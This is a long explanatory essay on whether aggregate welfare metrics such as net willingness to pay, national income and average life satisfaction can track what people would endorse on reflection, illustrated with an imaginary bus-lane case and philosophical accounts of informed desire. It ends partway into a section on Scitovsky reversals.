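# Whether aggregate welfare metrics can track what people would endorse on reflection

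## Aggregate welfare metrics and the test of reflective endorsement

An aggregate welfare metric is a single number, built from facts about many people, that economists and officials use to judge how well a society is doing or which of two policies is better. The best known is gross domestic product, and others include the net benefit calculated in a cost-benefit analysis and the average score that a country's residents give their own lives. United States federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993, as Robinson recounts in *Guidance Is Not Enough* (2025). British officials estimate the "social value" of spending proposals. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) bases this concept on welfare economics, the branch of economics that evaluates policies by their effects on people's well-being.

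Aggregate welfare metrics get part of their authority from the idea that the people whose welfare they measure would approve of the results. Immediate approval is a weak standard, since people misread proposals, follow habits and change their minds. Reflective endorsement is a stronger standard. It is the approval a person would give, and keep, after learning the relevant facts and thinking carefully. A metric tracks reflective endorsement to the extent that it ranks options as people would on reflection.

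### What the metrics add up

Cost-benefit analysis usually rests on net willingness to pay. A person's willingness to pay is the most she would give up to get something, and her willingness to accept is the least she would take to go without it. An analyst adds up what the gainers from a project would pay for it, subtracts what the losers would accept to put up with it, and recommends the project if the result is positive.

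Money serves as the common measure of welfare for lack of a better one. Nineteenth-century utilitarians supposed that an observer could in theory measure happiness as a scale measures weight, then add it up across people. Most twentieth-century economists gave this up, as Feldman explains in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, because nobody knew how to test a claim that one situation is five times as good for Eve as another, or how to put Eve's happiness and Adam's on one scale. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, compared the problem to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. Averaging the readings requires choosing weights, and equal weights are only one option.

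Hicks wanted to judge policies without assigning weights to different people's gains and losses. A Pareto improvement needs no weights because it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. But hardly any public policy qualifies, since a new road, tax or rule nearly always hurts somebody. In 1939, Nicholas Kaldor and Hicks therefore proposed the compensation test. Kaldor's version approves a change if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. A second version, usually attributed to Hicks, approves a change if the losers could not pay the winners enough to forgo it. Neither version requires anyone to actually pay. Kaldor's example was the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, Britain's restrictions on grain imports, which hurt landowners and helped people who bought bread. Kaldor thought that whether to compensate the landowners was a political question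 that economists could not answer as economists.

Economic efficiency is the state in which no further change passes the compensation test. Graaff (1989), in *Kaldor on Welfare*, concluded that a test of efficiency is the best way to regard Kaldor's proposal, which leaves open whether an efficient change is also a good one. (The test can also contradict itself, approving both a move and its reversal.)

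National income, which is closely related to gross domestic product, is roughly the money value of the goods and services a society produces or consumes in a year. It leaves out most of what nobody sells, such as a parent's care or a quiet street. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, a rise in national income may reflect a rise in social welfare, but only under stringent assumptions, most conspicuously that the distribution of incomes is already the best one for society.

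Average life satisfaction measures welfare without using money. Interviewers ask people to rate their life as a whole, usually from 0 to 10, and statisticians average the answers. The OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom* describes the British version for use in policy. Its unit, the WELLBY, is one point on the scale for one person for one year.

The fourth family, social welfare functions, is more general. A social welfare function is a rule that turns everyone's level of welfare into one ranking of social states. Economists write it as W(U₁, …, Uₙ), where U₁ is the first person's welfare, and so on. The choice of W is an ethical judgment. A utilitarian function adds up the levels, while a maximin function considers only the level of the worst-off person. Theorists have constructed a continuum of functions between those two.

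### A bus lane and three residents

Imagine a town with three residents. Its council can repaint a bus lane as an ordinary traffic lane at almost no cost. Amira earns £100,000 a year and drives to an office. Ben earns £40,000 delivering parcels from a van. Carol earns £10,000 and takes the bus to early cleaning shifts.

With the bus lane gone, Carol's bus arrives too late for one shift a week. She loses £1,200 a year in wages, which nobody else earns in her place, and her other journeys get longer and less reliable. Ben fits in more deliveries and earns £700 more, but the extra work takes up evening time that he values at £200. Amira gets home sooner, and her salary doesn't change. The figures are imaginary, and an explanation of the last row follows the table.

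| | Amira | Ben | Carol | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money value of the change, per year | +£3,000 | +£500 | −£2,000 | total +£1,500 |
| Change in earnings | £0 | +£700 | −£1,200 | total −£500 |
| Life satisfaction | 7.5 to 7.8 | 7.0 to 7.1 | 6.0 to 5.8 | average up from 6.83 to 6.90 |
| Change in welfare, if welfare is the logarithm of income | +0.030 | +0.012 | −0.223 | total −0.181 |

Amira and Ben would together pay £3,500 for the change, and Carol would accept £2,000 in compensation. Net willingness to pay is therefore £1,500, so the change passes the compensation test. National income falls, because it counts Carol's lost wages but not Amira's free time. Average life satisfaction rises slightly.

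The last row is a simple social welfare function. It adds up everyone's welfare, assuming that each person's welfare grows with the logarithm of their income. This is a common way to express falling marginal utility of income, which means that an extra pound adds less to the welfare of someone who already has more. The row treats each person's gain or loss in money as a change in income. Carol's £2,000 loss is a fifth of what she lives on, and by this measure her welfare loss is more than five times as large as the two gains combined.

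The council has two totals in favour of repainting and two against, with no dispute about the facts. Much of the disagreement is about weights. If the last row had counted every pound equally, whoever held it, it would have matched the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes compensation tests as typically biased towards the rich, because people with money can offer a lot for whatever they want. Hicks had noticed something similar in the older welfare economics of Alfred Marshall and A. C. Pigou, whose totals ignored how much more a pound means to a poor person. A maximin function would also reject the repainting, since Carol is the worst off before and after, in both income and satisfaction.

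A single metric can also give two results, depending on the question asked. If the council asks Carol what she would pay to keep the bus lane, her small income limits her answer to, say, £900. If it asks what she would accept to lose the lane, her answer might be £2,000. If drivers value the repainting at £1,700 in total, it reaches the required total under the first question but not the second. To choose between the questions, the council must decide whether Carol has a claim to the lane, which it cannot do by adding up valuations.

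If the council taxed Amira and Ben and gave Carol her £2,000, the repainting would become a Pareto improvement. The compensation test gives the same result even if Carol gets nothing. Hicks was uneasy about this. Past reforms without compensation had left "a roll of victims, sufficient to give all sound policy a bad name", and Hicks thought economists should get used to considering each reform together with some measure of compensation. But Hicks did not claim that the losers should always get it.

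### Four senses of wanting

Does Amira want the bus lane gone? The answer depends on what "want" means, and at least four meanings are in use.

Her choices suggest that she does. She already pays a £6 toll elsewhere to avoid a ten-minute queue. The new lane would save her ten minutes on each of 500 trips a year, so an analyst who works from her behaviour would put its value to her at £3,000 a year. Economists call a preference inferred from behaviour a revealed preference.

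She may give a different figure when asked. On a council questionnaire she writes that she would pay £1,000, which may be nearer the truth, or she may be guessing or keeping the figure low in case the council sends a bill. *Ethics and technique in welfare economics* (Baujard, 2022) lists the known weaknesses of such answers: people answer strategically, put a higher price on what they already have, and drift towards the first number the questionnaire mentions. Happiness ratings are also problematic because they depend heavily on the wording of the question and the choice of scale.

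Amira would also value the lane differently if she were better informed. Suppose that traffic engineers expect the new lane to fill up, so that the ten minutes saved soon shrink to two. If Amira knew this, the lane would be worth £600 to her, and the town's net willingness to pay would drop from £1,500 to minus £900, even with Ben's figure unchanged. The economist Pigou warned in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951) that people desire things in the hope of satisfactions that the things do not bring. Following the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, he added that even without any mistake, the strength of a desire need not match the satisfaction from fulfilling it. Philosophical theories known as full-information accounts identify a person's good with what an informed and rational version of that person would want for the actual one.

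Finally, there is what Amira would endorse on reflection. She might think about the lane for a few weeks, talk to Carol, and conclude that it should stay even if repainting it would save her the full ten minutes. She could conclude this without finding that she had been wrong about her own interests. Her conclusion is a considered judgment, meaning one formed calmly, with knowledge of the facts, and without letting her own stake distort it. It concerns the whole arrangement, including Carol's mornings. Reflection could equally lead Carol to accept her loss, if she believed that a town that always decided by net benefit would serve her well over a lifetime.

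This last sense limits what even a perfect measure of welfare could do. One reason Baujard cites for separating preferences from well-being, drawing on the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson, is that people care about things other than their own well-being. Someone who approves of a policy out of fairness or loyalty may still approve of it even if it leaves them worse off. A metric could therefore measure everyone's welfare without error and still rank policies differently from how those people would rank them.

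### Three meanings of tracking

According to Baujard, one measure tracks another when the two tend to rise and fall together. A government may have one conception of well-being but, for practical reasons, measure something else as a proxy. If the two do not move together, a policy can raise the proxy while lowering well-being. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, recommended money as a proxy for people's pleasures and pains because information about them was costly to collect and easy to falsify, and he encouraged legislators to check that the proxy was adequate. When reflective endorsement is what matters, the claim that a proxy tracks it can mean three things, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another.

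Tracking can mean a correlation across existing societies. Among a hundred towns, those with higher incomes or higher average satisfaction may well be the ones whose residents would, on reflection, approve of how they live. Well-off towns tend to have things people approve of, such as decent clinics, safe streets and honest councils.

It can also mean that the metric ranks single policies correctly. The hundred towns offer little evidence of this, because a metric may rank towns well and still misjudge most lane repaintings. The differences between towns are large and have many causes, while repainting a lane is a small change with one winner who gains a lot and a loser who can't easily bear the loss.

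Ranking policies is difficult even for someone who treats people's choices as decisive, because choices reveal preferences only between the options offered. In an example of Baujard's, 56% of a population choose cars over buses and 52% choose taxis over the metro. The share who hold both preferences could be anywhere between 8% and 52%, so a planner can't conclude that most people favour a system of cars and taxis. If every value in that range is equally likely, the chance that the share exceeds half is 2 in 44, which matches the 4.55% that Baujard reports. That figure probably understates the chance that most people would favour the package, because it leaves out anyone who much prefers cars to buses but slightly prefers the metro to taxis, and who might still vote for cars and taxis together. Still, nobody offered the population the package, so their choices don't show whether most of them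 would favour it.

The third meaning concerns what happens once people try to raise the number. Suppose the town's grant from central government depends on its total net benefit. Officials then have reason to look for projects that help people like Amira, whose gains are large in monetary terms and easy to document, and to ask people like Carol what they would pay rather than what they would accept. The total rises without anyone falsifying a figure. A metric that ranked policies well may rank them badly once budgets depend on it.

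The British Treasury has run into a mild form of this problem. Its *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) found that decisions still put too much emphasis on benefit-cost ratios. The Treasury replied that it does not endorse arbitrary thresholds and that a ratio below one does not automatically mean poor value for money. The 2026 guidance, as London Datastore summarises it in *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review*, treats value for money as a balanced judgement that no single headline metric determines. The review shows that officials relied on the ratio more than its makers intended, but it doesn't show that this made the ratio less accurate, which is what the third meaning is about.

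### Why the evidence is indirect

Nobody has observed what a whole population would endorse on reflection, or even, with any certainty, what one person would. Somebody has to choose which facts to give Amira and in what order, and that choice may steer her. Careful thought has no natural end, so a view she holds after one month might change after two. Whatever view she reaches, her account of it is still a self-report, with the usual weaknesses.

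Researchers have approached the question in several ways. Philosophers work out what informed and careful approval would involve, but this does not show what any actual person would approve. Mathematical results show which outcomes a metric must rank higher under given assumptions, but a real town may not meet those assumptions. Some legal scholars and economists argue that people would consent to efficiency as a general rule before they knew whether they would gain or lose by it, but this consent is hypothetical.

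Evidence about real people bears more directly on what they would endorse on reflection, but it is narrower. Surveys can compare what people say they want with the satisfaction scores they report. In experiments, researchers give people new information or a second chance to choose, and record who changes their choice. These experiments come closest to observing reflection, though they usually last about an hour and involve small stakes. There are also records of how governments used their welfare totals, and of some rankings that the public would not accept. Some proposals would give a chosen metric a larger role in government. The most developed is futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's plan to let elected bodies define a measure of national welfare and let betting markets pick the policies expected to raise it. No country has adopted it, so the case for and against it rests mostly on argument.

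## Philosophical accounts of what people would endorse on reflection

Finding out what a town's residents would endorse on reflection involves two questions, which philosophers have mostly studied separately. The first is how a person should settle her views about rules and institutions, such as whether the council should decide by net benefit. The best-known method is reflective equilibrium. The second is what is good for the person herself. According to full-information accounts, it is what she would want if she knew enough and reasoned well.

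### Reflective equilibrium

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the method now called reflective equilibrium in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), in a discussion of logic. People defend an inference by showing that it follows a sound rule, and they defend the rule by showing that it leads to inferences they accept. Goodman thought this circle was harmless. When a rule and an inference clash, a reasoner drops whichever she is more willing to give up. John Rawls named the method and applied it to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

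Suppose Ben, the van driver, wants to know how his council should choose projects. He starts from his considered judgments, though he should be wary of his view on the bus lane because he stands to gain from repainting it. He is confident that the town was right to dig a flood drain, although the work closed his street for a month. He then looks for a principle that would lead to the judgments he trusts, and tries choosing whichever project has the greatest net willingness to pay. By this rule, the town was right to dig the drain, but it should also repaint the lane at Carol's expense, which Ben can't accept even though he would gain. He has to revise either the rule or the judgment. He might give more weight to a pound that goes to a poorer person, check what the new rule implies about the drain, and keep adjusting until his rules and judgments agree.

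Philosophers call this a narrow equilibrium. To reach a wide one, Ben would also consider the principles other people have proposed, their arguments, and what is known about how people and economies behave. Either kind is provisional, because a new case can give him reason to revise it.

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls declined to ask whether two people who used reflective equilibrium would arrive at the same principles, and wrote that for the purposes of the book only his own views and the reader's counted. The moral philosopher Richard Brandt objected that if nothing independent supports the judgments a person starts with, making them coherent only reshuffles her prejudices. Wide reflective equilibrium partly answers this objection, because she has to face arguments from people who don't share her starting points. But she still decides which of those arguments to accept by her own standards.

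### Full-information accounts of a person's good

Brandt started from desires and tested them against facts. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he described a process he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. Brandt counted any desire that remains afterward as rational, whatever it is a desire for. If Amira still wants the new traffic lane after dwelling on the engineers' forecast that it will fill up, her desire is rational by this test.

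The economist John Harsanyi proposed a similar test, based on the preferences people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, notes that Harsanyi also wanted to exclude "clearly antisocial preferences", such as those arising from sadism or envy. That exclusion is a moral judgment, which factual information alone cannot supply.

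Simple versions of the idea miss some things that are good for a person. It would be good for Carol to look up the new bus timetable, but a fully informed Carol would have no wish to, because she would already know it. The philosopher Peter Railton avoided this problem by treating the informed person as an adviser to the actual one. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, quotes Railton's formula, on which a person's good is "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he contemplated his present situation with full and vivid information about himself and his circumstances, and made no mistakes in his thinking or in choosing means to his ends. A fully informed Carol would want the actual Carol to look up the timetable, so looking it up is good for her.

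*An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) retells Railton's example of Lonnie, who feels unwell and wants milk. An informed Lonnie would know that clear liquids would help more, and would want his actual self to want those instead. Lonnie might also develop this desire without advice. If he happens to drink something clear and feels better, he may choose it again the next time, perhaps without knowing why, and eventually come to want it.

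This gives economists some reason to trust choices that people make often and whose results they soon feel. Amira's choice of route to work may be one of these. Nobody gets the same practice at choosing a pension or a town plan, so the mechanism gives economists no comparable reason to trust valuations of those.

David Enoch asked why someone who thinks that wanting a thing makes it good should care about informed desires at all. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) discusses Enoch's comparison with a watch. Changing a watch's battery makes sense because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, a new battery could not make the reading more accurate. Enoch argued that the natural reason for improving a person's desires likewise assumes an independent fact about her good that her desires can match.

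Sobel answered with an analogy to tasting ice cream. Someone who wants to find out which flavour she likes best can rinse her mouth between samples and vary the order. Her favourite flavour depends entirely on her liking it, but these steps help her respond to the ice cream itself rather than to a leftover taste such as toothpaste. Information plays the same role for other desires, since it lets people respond to what an option would be like. This answer seems right about information, but it gives less support to idealisations that change the person in other ways, such as by giving her unlimited intelligence.

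The dispute affects whether a welfare metric can be right when it conflicts with what people would endorse on reflection. If Sobel is right, an informed person's desires determine what is good for her, so a metric that conflicts with them is wrong. On Enoch's view, those desires are better treated as evidence of what is good for her. They might be the best evidence available, but a metric could in principle be more accurate.

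### Endorsing a desire and endorsing an arrangement

People can also approve or disapprove of their own desires. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt described an addict who wants a drug but also has a second-order desire not to be moved by that craving. Frankfurt thought this second-order desire showed that the addict did not identify with the craving. An economist who looked only at the addict's purchases would record only the craving. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard argued that this kind of reflection is the source of reasons in general. A person can step back from an impulse and ask whether to treat it as a reason to act, and her answer depends on how she understands herself, perhaps as a parent or as a citizen.

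Endorsing a desire is different from endorsing a social arrangement. Amira can decide that the bus lane should stay without disowning her wish for a shorter drive. Ben may regret his urge to deliver parcels every evening and still approve of a town that leaves such choices to its residents. Even if a council could remove every desire that its owner disowned and add up the satisfaction of the rest, residents might reject a policy of maximising the total. To decide whether to accept the policy, they would need something like Ben's exercise in reflective equilibrium, which full-information accounts were not designed to replace.

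### Comparing whole lives

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argued that the full-information approach is unworkable. A person can appreciate some lives only by living them, and living one can change how she would experience another. Suppose Carol's adviser must compare Carol's present life with life as a professional violinist. If the adviser lives the violinist's life first, she brings its memories and ambitions to the early cleaning shifts, and so never learns what the shifts are like for Carol. If she forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, she must judge the lives from a viewpoint she had in none of them. Sobel doubted that suddenly remembering a life would be enough like living it, and suggested that the process might drive the adviser mad.

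Connie Rosati reached a similar conclusion in 1995. Norlin (1995) reviews her article under the same title, *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, and describes her example of someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Unlike a choice between licorice and peach ice cream, which leaves a person's tastes as they were, this is a choice about which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle, and fully appreciating either life requires being a certain sort of person. Rosati argued that an adviser who could appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own from which to prefer one of them.

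Norlin replied that Rosati had shown only that a fully informed adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. An account could also require less of the adviser. If full information means everything the person herself is capable of knowing, the adviser no longer has to inhabit incompatible lives. In *Against utilitarianism*, an online outline of the debate, Gwern identifies the weak point as Sobel's assumption that the adviser must never make a mistake. Someone who allowed mistakes could accept an adviser who compared lives roughly, two at a time.

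Fumagalli defends welfare economics in the same way. He separates ideal preferences, which people would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, from informed preferences, which they can form from accurate information and careful judgment. He concedes that the ideal version is untenable and defends the informed one, adding that the amount of information required may vary with the person and the choice. This makes the standard usable, but someone has to decide how much information is enough. Sobel and Rosati largely do not address that decision, because they argue against requiring complete information.

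For the bus lane, the modest standard is probably adequate. Carol needs to know about journey times and lost shifts, and perhaps something about Amira's and Ben's working days, but not what it is like to be a violinist. The difficulty returns with policies that change what people care about. Suppose a government plans a dam that would force the people of a farming village to move to a city. After ten years there, they might prefer the city's wages and schools, though they might have preferred their land if they had spent those years on the farm.

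In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist considers a harder case, in which a person will always prefer the life she didn't choose. She knows that she will prefer being unmarried if she marries, and being married if she doesn't. Even full information about her future attitudes gives her no fixed standard for choosing. A later satisfaction survey would record disappointment either way, without showing which choice was better.

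### How the facts are presented

Brandt wanted people to represent the relevant information to themselves in "an ideally vivid way". Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objected that the same facts can be vivid in more than one form, and that different forms can leave a person with different desires. Suppose Amira reads a table of missed shifts and decides that losing the bus lane is a pity but tolerable. If she had watched a film of Carol waiting in the rain at five in the morning, she might have opposed it. The table and the film could contain the same information about Carol's working week.

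Restricting the exercise to relevant facts does not help either, if a fact is relevant only when it would change the person's desire. Any fact that failed to change Amira's desire would then be irrelevant by definition, so she would always count as fully informed when her desire stayed the same.

According to Gwern's summary of a 1995 article by Don Loeb, another critic of the approach, learning enough might take several lifetimes, and judgments about what is good for a person might change whenever more information came in. Loeb did not think it would help to stop at the science of the person's own day. What was good for a nineteenth-century patient would then depend on nineteenth-century medicine, which is hard to believe when doctors still treated patients by bleeding them.

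Sobel's ice-cream tasting suggests a partial answer. Tasters vary the order and clear their palates so that accidents of procedure do not decide the result, and a council could similarly show some residents the film first and others the table. If Amira would oppose the repainting after any fair presentation, the choice of presentation does not matter. If her answer varies, averaging her answers would only hide that she has no settled view. Researchers who let people revise their choices in experiments have the same problem on a small scale.

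### The adviser as a stranger

Carol might grant that an informed version of herself could exist and still ask why she should listen to it. Loeb thought that a fully informed self would be so unlike the actual person that its wishes, even its wishes for her, might have no bearing on her good. Rosati observed that a person might deny that the informed self is "really her". In Norlin's account, Rosati's example is a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed self would have to empathize with her friends to understand the discomfort this causes. If the woman herself lacks empathy, the informed self's advice may not move her, just as someone who hates chocolate would not be moved by hearing that an imaginary self obsessed with chocolate would order chocolate pie.

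Railton accepted the principle behind this objection. Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, quotes his remark that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" if it could fail to engage that person in any way, even when he was rational and aware. The advice version of the theory answers some of the objection. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving complicated theorems. The informed self wants hard problems for himself, but he need not recommend them to the labourer, because he knows the labourer would get nothing from them. Even Sobel agreed that Railton's version does not treat the two selves as having the same interests.

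A harder problem for Shemmer is the adviser's motives. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, we learn about John's goals but nothing about the neighbour's good. An informed self could likewise want a life of leisure for himself and hard work for his actual counterpart. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because being benevolent towards someone means caring about her well-being, which the theory was supposed to define. Shemmer proposes instead that the advice must make sense to someone whom the actual person has good reason to trust. In his example, the informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the evidence permits but does not require, and then wants the actual self to convert. The actual self can reasonably refuse, because the only reason she has been given is that the informed self would like her to convert.

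Rosati was unsure how far her objection went. She allowed that the informed standpoint could have authority if it addressed the concerns that led the person to seek a wider view. She also held that full-information accounts cannot properly address what kind of person to be, because they identify people with their current motives. Beaulieu replied in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals are already part of what motivates her. If Carol wants to become more patient, for example, an adviser who worked from her motives would take that into account.

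Tiberius, in *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, idealises a person's life instead of the person, so her account doesn't rely on an idealised self who might be a stranger to the actual person. She starts from what people value, which includes what they plan around, respond to emotionally and use to judge how their lives are going. A person's life goes well to the extent that she fulfils values that suit her emotions, that she can pursue together, and that she continues to see as making her life go well. She can still be mistaken about what to value. Someone with anorexia may value thinness, but pursuing it destroys her health and might kill her, which would prevent her from fulfilling any of her other values. This criticism appeals only to things she already cares about or needs in order to pursue what she cares about.

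Raibley describes a family of theories of this kind, which leave out mere urges because valuing something requires a stable attitude in its favour that the person takes to represent who she is and wants to be. Carol's commitment to her children probably meets this requirement, even on mornings when she would rather be asleep, but the urge to knock down icicles does not.

The approach describes how people judge their lives more plausibly than full-information accounts do, but it is less precise. Tiberius discusses Bob, who values both meaningful work and his family. Giving up one to concentrate on the other would probably be bad for him, partly because working all the time often brings no more progress and would harm his health. But he could combine the two in several ways, and Tiberius concludes that no single life is best for him and that several are roughly equally good. An analyst who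 gave each of these lives an exact score would be adding precision that Bob's values lack.

### When people's reflections differ

Even one person's reflection can lead to conflicting conclusions. Raibley asks at what age someone should imagine herself fully informed, since her informed preferences might differ at 18, 50 and 85 for reasons unrelated to information. The order of reflection can matter too. Suppose Ben had first considered twenty uncontroversial projects like the flood drain. He might have come to trust the net-benefit rule so much that, when it went against Carol, he dismissed his unease as sentiment. If he had considered the bus lane first, he might have dropped the rule before coming to trust it that much. Either way, he could end with a coherent set of views, and the method of reflective equilibrium doesn't determine which route was right.

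Some differences in what people would endorse on reflection are harmless. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, expected that no one kind of life would suit everybody, and a town can have both a chess club and a football pitch. The bus lane is different because the council must make one choice for all three residents. It could count votes or weigh informed preferences by their strength, but either procedure requires deciding how much weight to give each resident's preferences. Hicks hoped to avoid that decision, but it is still needed however much the residents reflect.

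A more cautious standard would use only the comparisons on which everyone's reflections agree. Suppose the council has three options, and Amira would pay Carol's £2,000 if the council required it. In the imaginary rankings below, 1 is the best, and Carol's ranking depends on the order in which she considers the arguments.

| | Keep the bus lane | Repaint and compensate Carol | Repaint without compensation |
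|---|---|---|---|
| Amira, on reflection | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Ben, on reflection | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Carol, by one route | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Carol, by another route | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Net willingness to pay | £0 | +£1,500 | +£1,500 |
| Change in welfare, if welfare is the logarithm of income | 0 | +0.022 | −0.181 |

The four rankings agree only that compensating Carol is better than leaving her uncompensated. Net willingness to pay scores those two options equally, since a payment from Amira to Carol adds as much as it subtracts. The logarithmic function ranks compensation higher, as the residents do. It also ranks keeping the lane below repainting with compensation, which the residents' reflections neither confirm nor refute, because Carol's answer depends on her route. Another metric might do better if the imaginary rankings were different, but any metric that ranks every option will make some comparisons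 that can't be checked against a standard based on agreement.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, proposed this kind of agreement as the goal for an AI far more capable than its makers. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up further together, and it would act where the resulting wishes cohered. Because the proposal is a method for finding out what people value, it can tolerate approximations that would be unacceptable in a definition of the good. One suggested refinement is to simulate many versions of each person, developing along different paths, and let them vote and trade. No version would have to live through every life and forget it, which removes Sobel's amnesia problem, but none could compare all the lives from experience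 either. Where the wishes failed to cohere, the outcome would depend on the voting rule, which someone would have to choose before the reflecting began.

### What a government can use

A government cannot put its citizens through Brandt's therapy or consult their informed selves. In *Well-Being Policy*, Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius (2015) asked which conception of well-being officials should use when citizens, like philosophers, disagree about what well-being is. They defended pragmatic subjectivism, the view that policies meant to improve people's well-being should promote what those people see as good for them, such as pleasure for a hedonist or excellence for a follower of Aristotle. Their argument rests on respect for persons and does not require subjectivism to be the true theory of well-being, so an official who believed in an objective list of goods could still accept pragmatic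 subjectivism as a rule for making policy.

Haybron and Tiberius argue that officials should promote "personal welfare values", the values that people regard as bearing on their own well-being, rather than whatever people happen to choose. In the bus lane case, the council would look to what Carol cares about in her working life and her mornings at home. Her willingness to pay would be only weak evidence of those values, given her income. Officials would have a starting point with each resident because, as Tiberius notes, almost everyone values health, happiness, friendship, family and meaningful work.

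Officials who rely on people's actual values will also adopt some of their mistakes. Fumagalli reports a standard worry that people come to prefer options that are bad for them because they have adapted to their circumstances. If Carol has stopped hoping for anything better than the early shift, a council that respects her values may do less for her than one that knew what she would want if she had more choices. But a council that overrides her must rely on its own guess about what she would want on reflection. Under pragmatic subjectivism, officials accept the risk of adopting people's mistakes to limit the risk of imposing their own guesses. The view also covers only what each person sees as good for herself, so the council would still have to decide how much Carol's mornings should count against Amira's.

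## Formal results: what efficiency tests measure

A council that adds up willingness to pay implicitly gives weights to Carol's mornings and Amira's, even if nobody discussed how to weigh them. A short derivation shows what those weights are.

### What a sum of willingness to pay adds up

Suppose a policy makes Carol's bus slightly more reliable and raises her welfare by a small amount, ΔU. Let λ be her marginal utility of income, the welfare she gets from one more pound. The most she would pay for the improvement is the sum w that would leave her exactly as well off as before. Giving up w pounds costs her about λ × w in welfare, so λ × w = ΔU, and therefore

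w = ΔU / λ

Adding this up over all residents gives

net willingness to pay = ΔU₁/λ₁ + ΔU₂/λ₂ + … + ΔUₙ/λₙ

The total adds up everyone's welfare gains and losses after dividing each by λ, the welfare that an extra pound gives that person. Since λ usually falls as income rises, the same gain in welfare counts for more the richer the person is.

If welfare grows with the logarithm of income, λ is 1 divided by income, and w is income times ΔU. If one person has an income of £20,000 and another £200,000, the poorer one would pay about £200 for a change that raises their welfare by 0.01, and the richer one would pay about £2,000. A policy that raises the richer person's welfare by 0.01 and lowers the poorer person's by 0.05 therefore passes, because the gain is worth about £2,000 and the loss about £1,000, even though total welfare falls by 0.04. The poorer person's welfare loss has to exceed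 ten times the richer person's gain before the sum of w turns negative.

Measuring value in something other than money does not help. Lozada (2024), in *A Neoclassical Theory of Use Value and its application to Social Decision-Making*, derived the same formula for an economy with no money, in which people value apples in bananas. The number of bananas someone would give for a few more apples is roughly the welfare she would get from those apples divided by the welfare she would get from one more banana. A person with hardly any bananas therefore offers few of them, however much she wants the apples.

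The formula holds only for small changes. For large ones, willingness to pay and willingness to accept diverge. Suppose an operation would improve the welfare of someone with an income of £20,000 as much as a tenfold rise in income would. If welfare is logarithmic in income, she would pay up to £18,000 for the operation but would need £180,000 to go without it. Her willingness to pay could never exceed £20,000, however large the benefit. Lozada therefore prefers the term "willingness and ability to pay", and gives the example of poor residents of "Cancer Alley", a polluted stretch of Louisiana. They live there because they lack wealth, but an analyst who looked only at what they pay for clean air might conclude that they don't mind the pollution.

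### When the sum agrees with social welfare

Whether these weights are wrong depends on the social welfare function. For any smooth function, let β be the rise in social welfare when a given person receives one more pound. A small policy then changes social welfare by

ΔW = β₁w₁ + β₂w₂ + … + βₙwₙ

If β is the same for everyone, this is the unweighted sum of willingness to pay multiplied by a constant, so the two always give the same answer about whether a small change is good.

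That would happen, for instance, if the distribution of income were already optimal. Suppose a government could move money between people at no cost, and had done so until no further transfer would increase its social welfare function. An extra pound would then be worth the same whoever received it. If the function adds up logarithmic welfare, the two people above would each need £110,000. If it gives some weight to what people have earned, the optimum could be elsewhere, so someone might accept the plain sum because she thinks existing incomes are fair.

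Even the best attainable distribution may not meet this condition. Suppose that for each pound taken from the richer person, only 60p reaches the poorer one, because of administration and lost work. A government would stop redistributing once a pound did five-thirds as much good in the poorer person's hands as in the richer person's, since going further would do more harm than good. The distribution would then be the best attainable, but the plain sum would still give the wrong weights, because it counts a pound the same for both people. This matters for the claim that taxes can take care of distribution.

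The other way is to correct the weights. With logarithmic welfare, an analyst can weight each person's pounds by 1 divided by their income, scaled so that the richer person's weight is 1 and the poorer person's is 10. The poorer person's £1,000 loss then counts as £10,000 against the richer person's £2,000 gain, and the policy fails. Some governments publish weights of this kind. The weights depend heavily on how fast the analyst assumes the value of a pound falls as income rises. If the weight were 1 divided by the square of income, the poorer person's weight would be 100.

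Lozada quotes the welfare economists Peter Hammond and Marc Fleurbaey, who wrote that most people find decisions based on unweighted sums "totally unacceptable from an ethical point of view". They may be right, but the algebra cannot support a claim about public opinion. It shows what people would be accepting if they accepted the unweighted sum.

### A change that passes in both directions

The compensation test also has a logical problem, which the economist Tibor Scitovsky discovered in 1941. The legal philosopher Jules Coleman later gave an example simple enough to work through by hand. Just, Schmitz and Zerbe (2012) retell it in *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* to answer it. In the version below, Ann and Bob both prefer one loaf and one cheese to two loaves or two cheeses.

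| | Ann | Bob |
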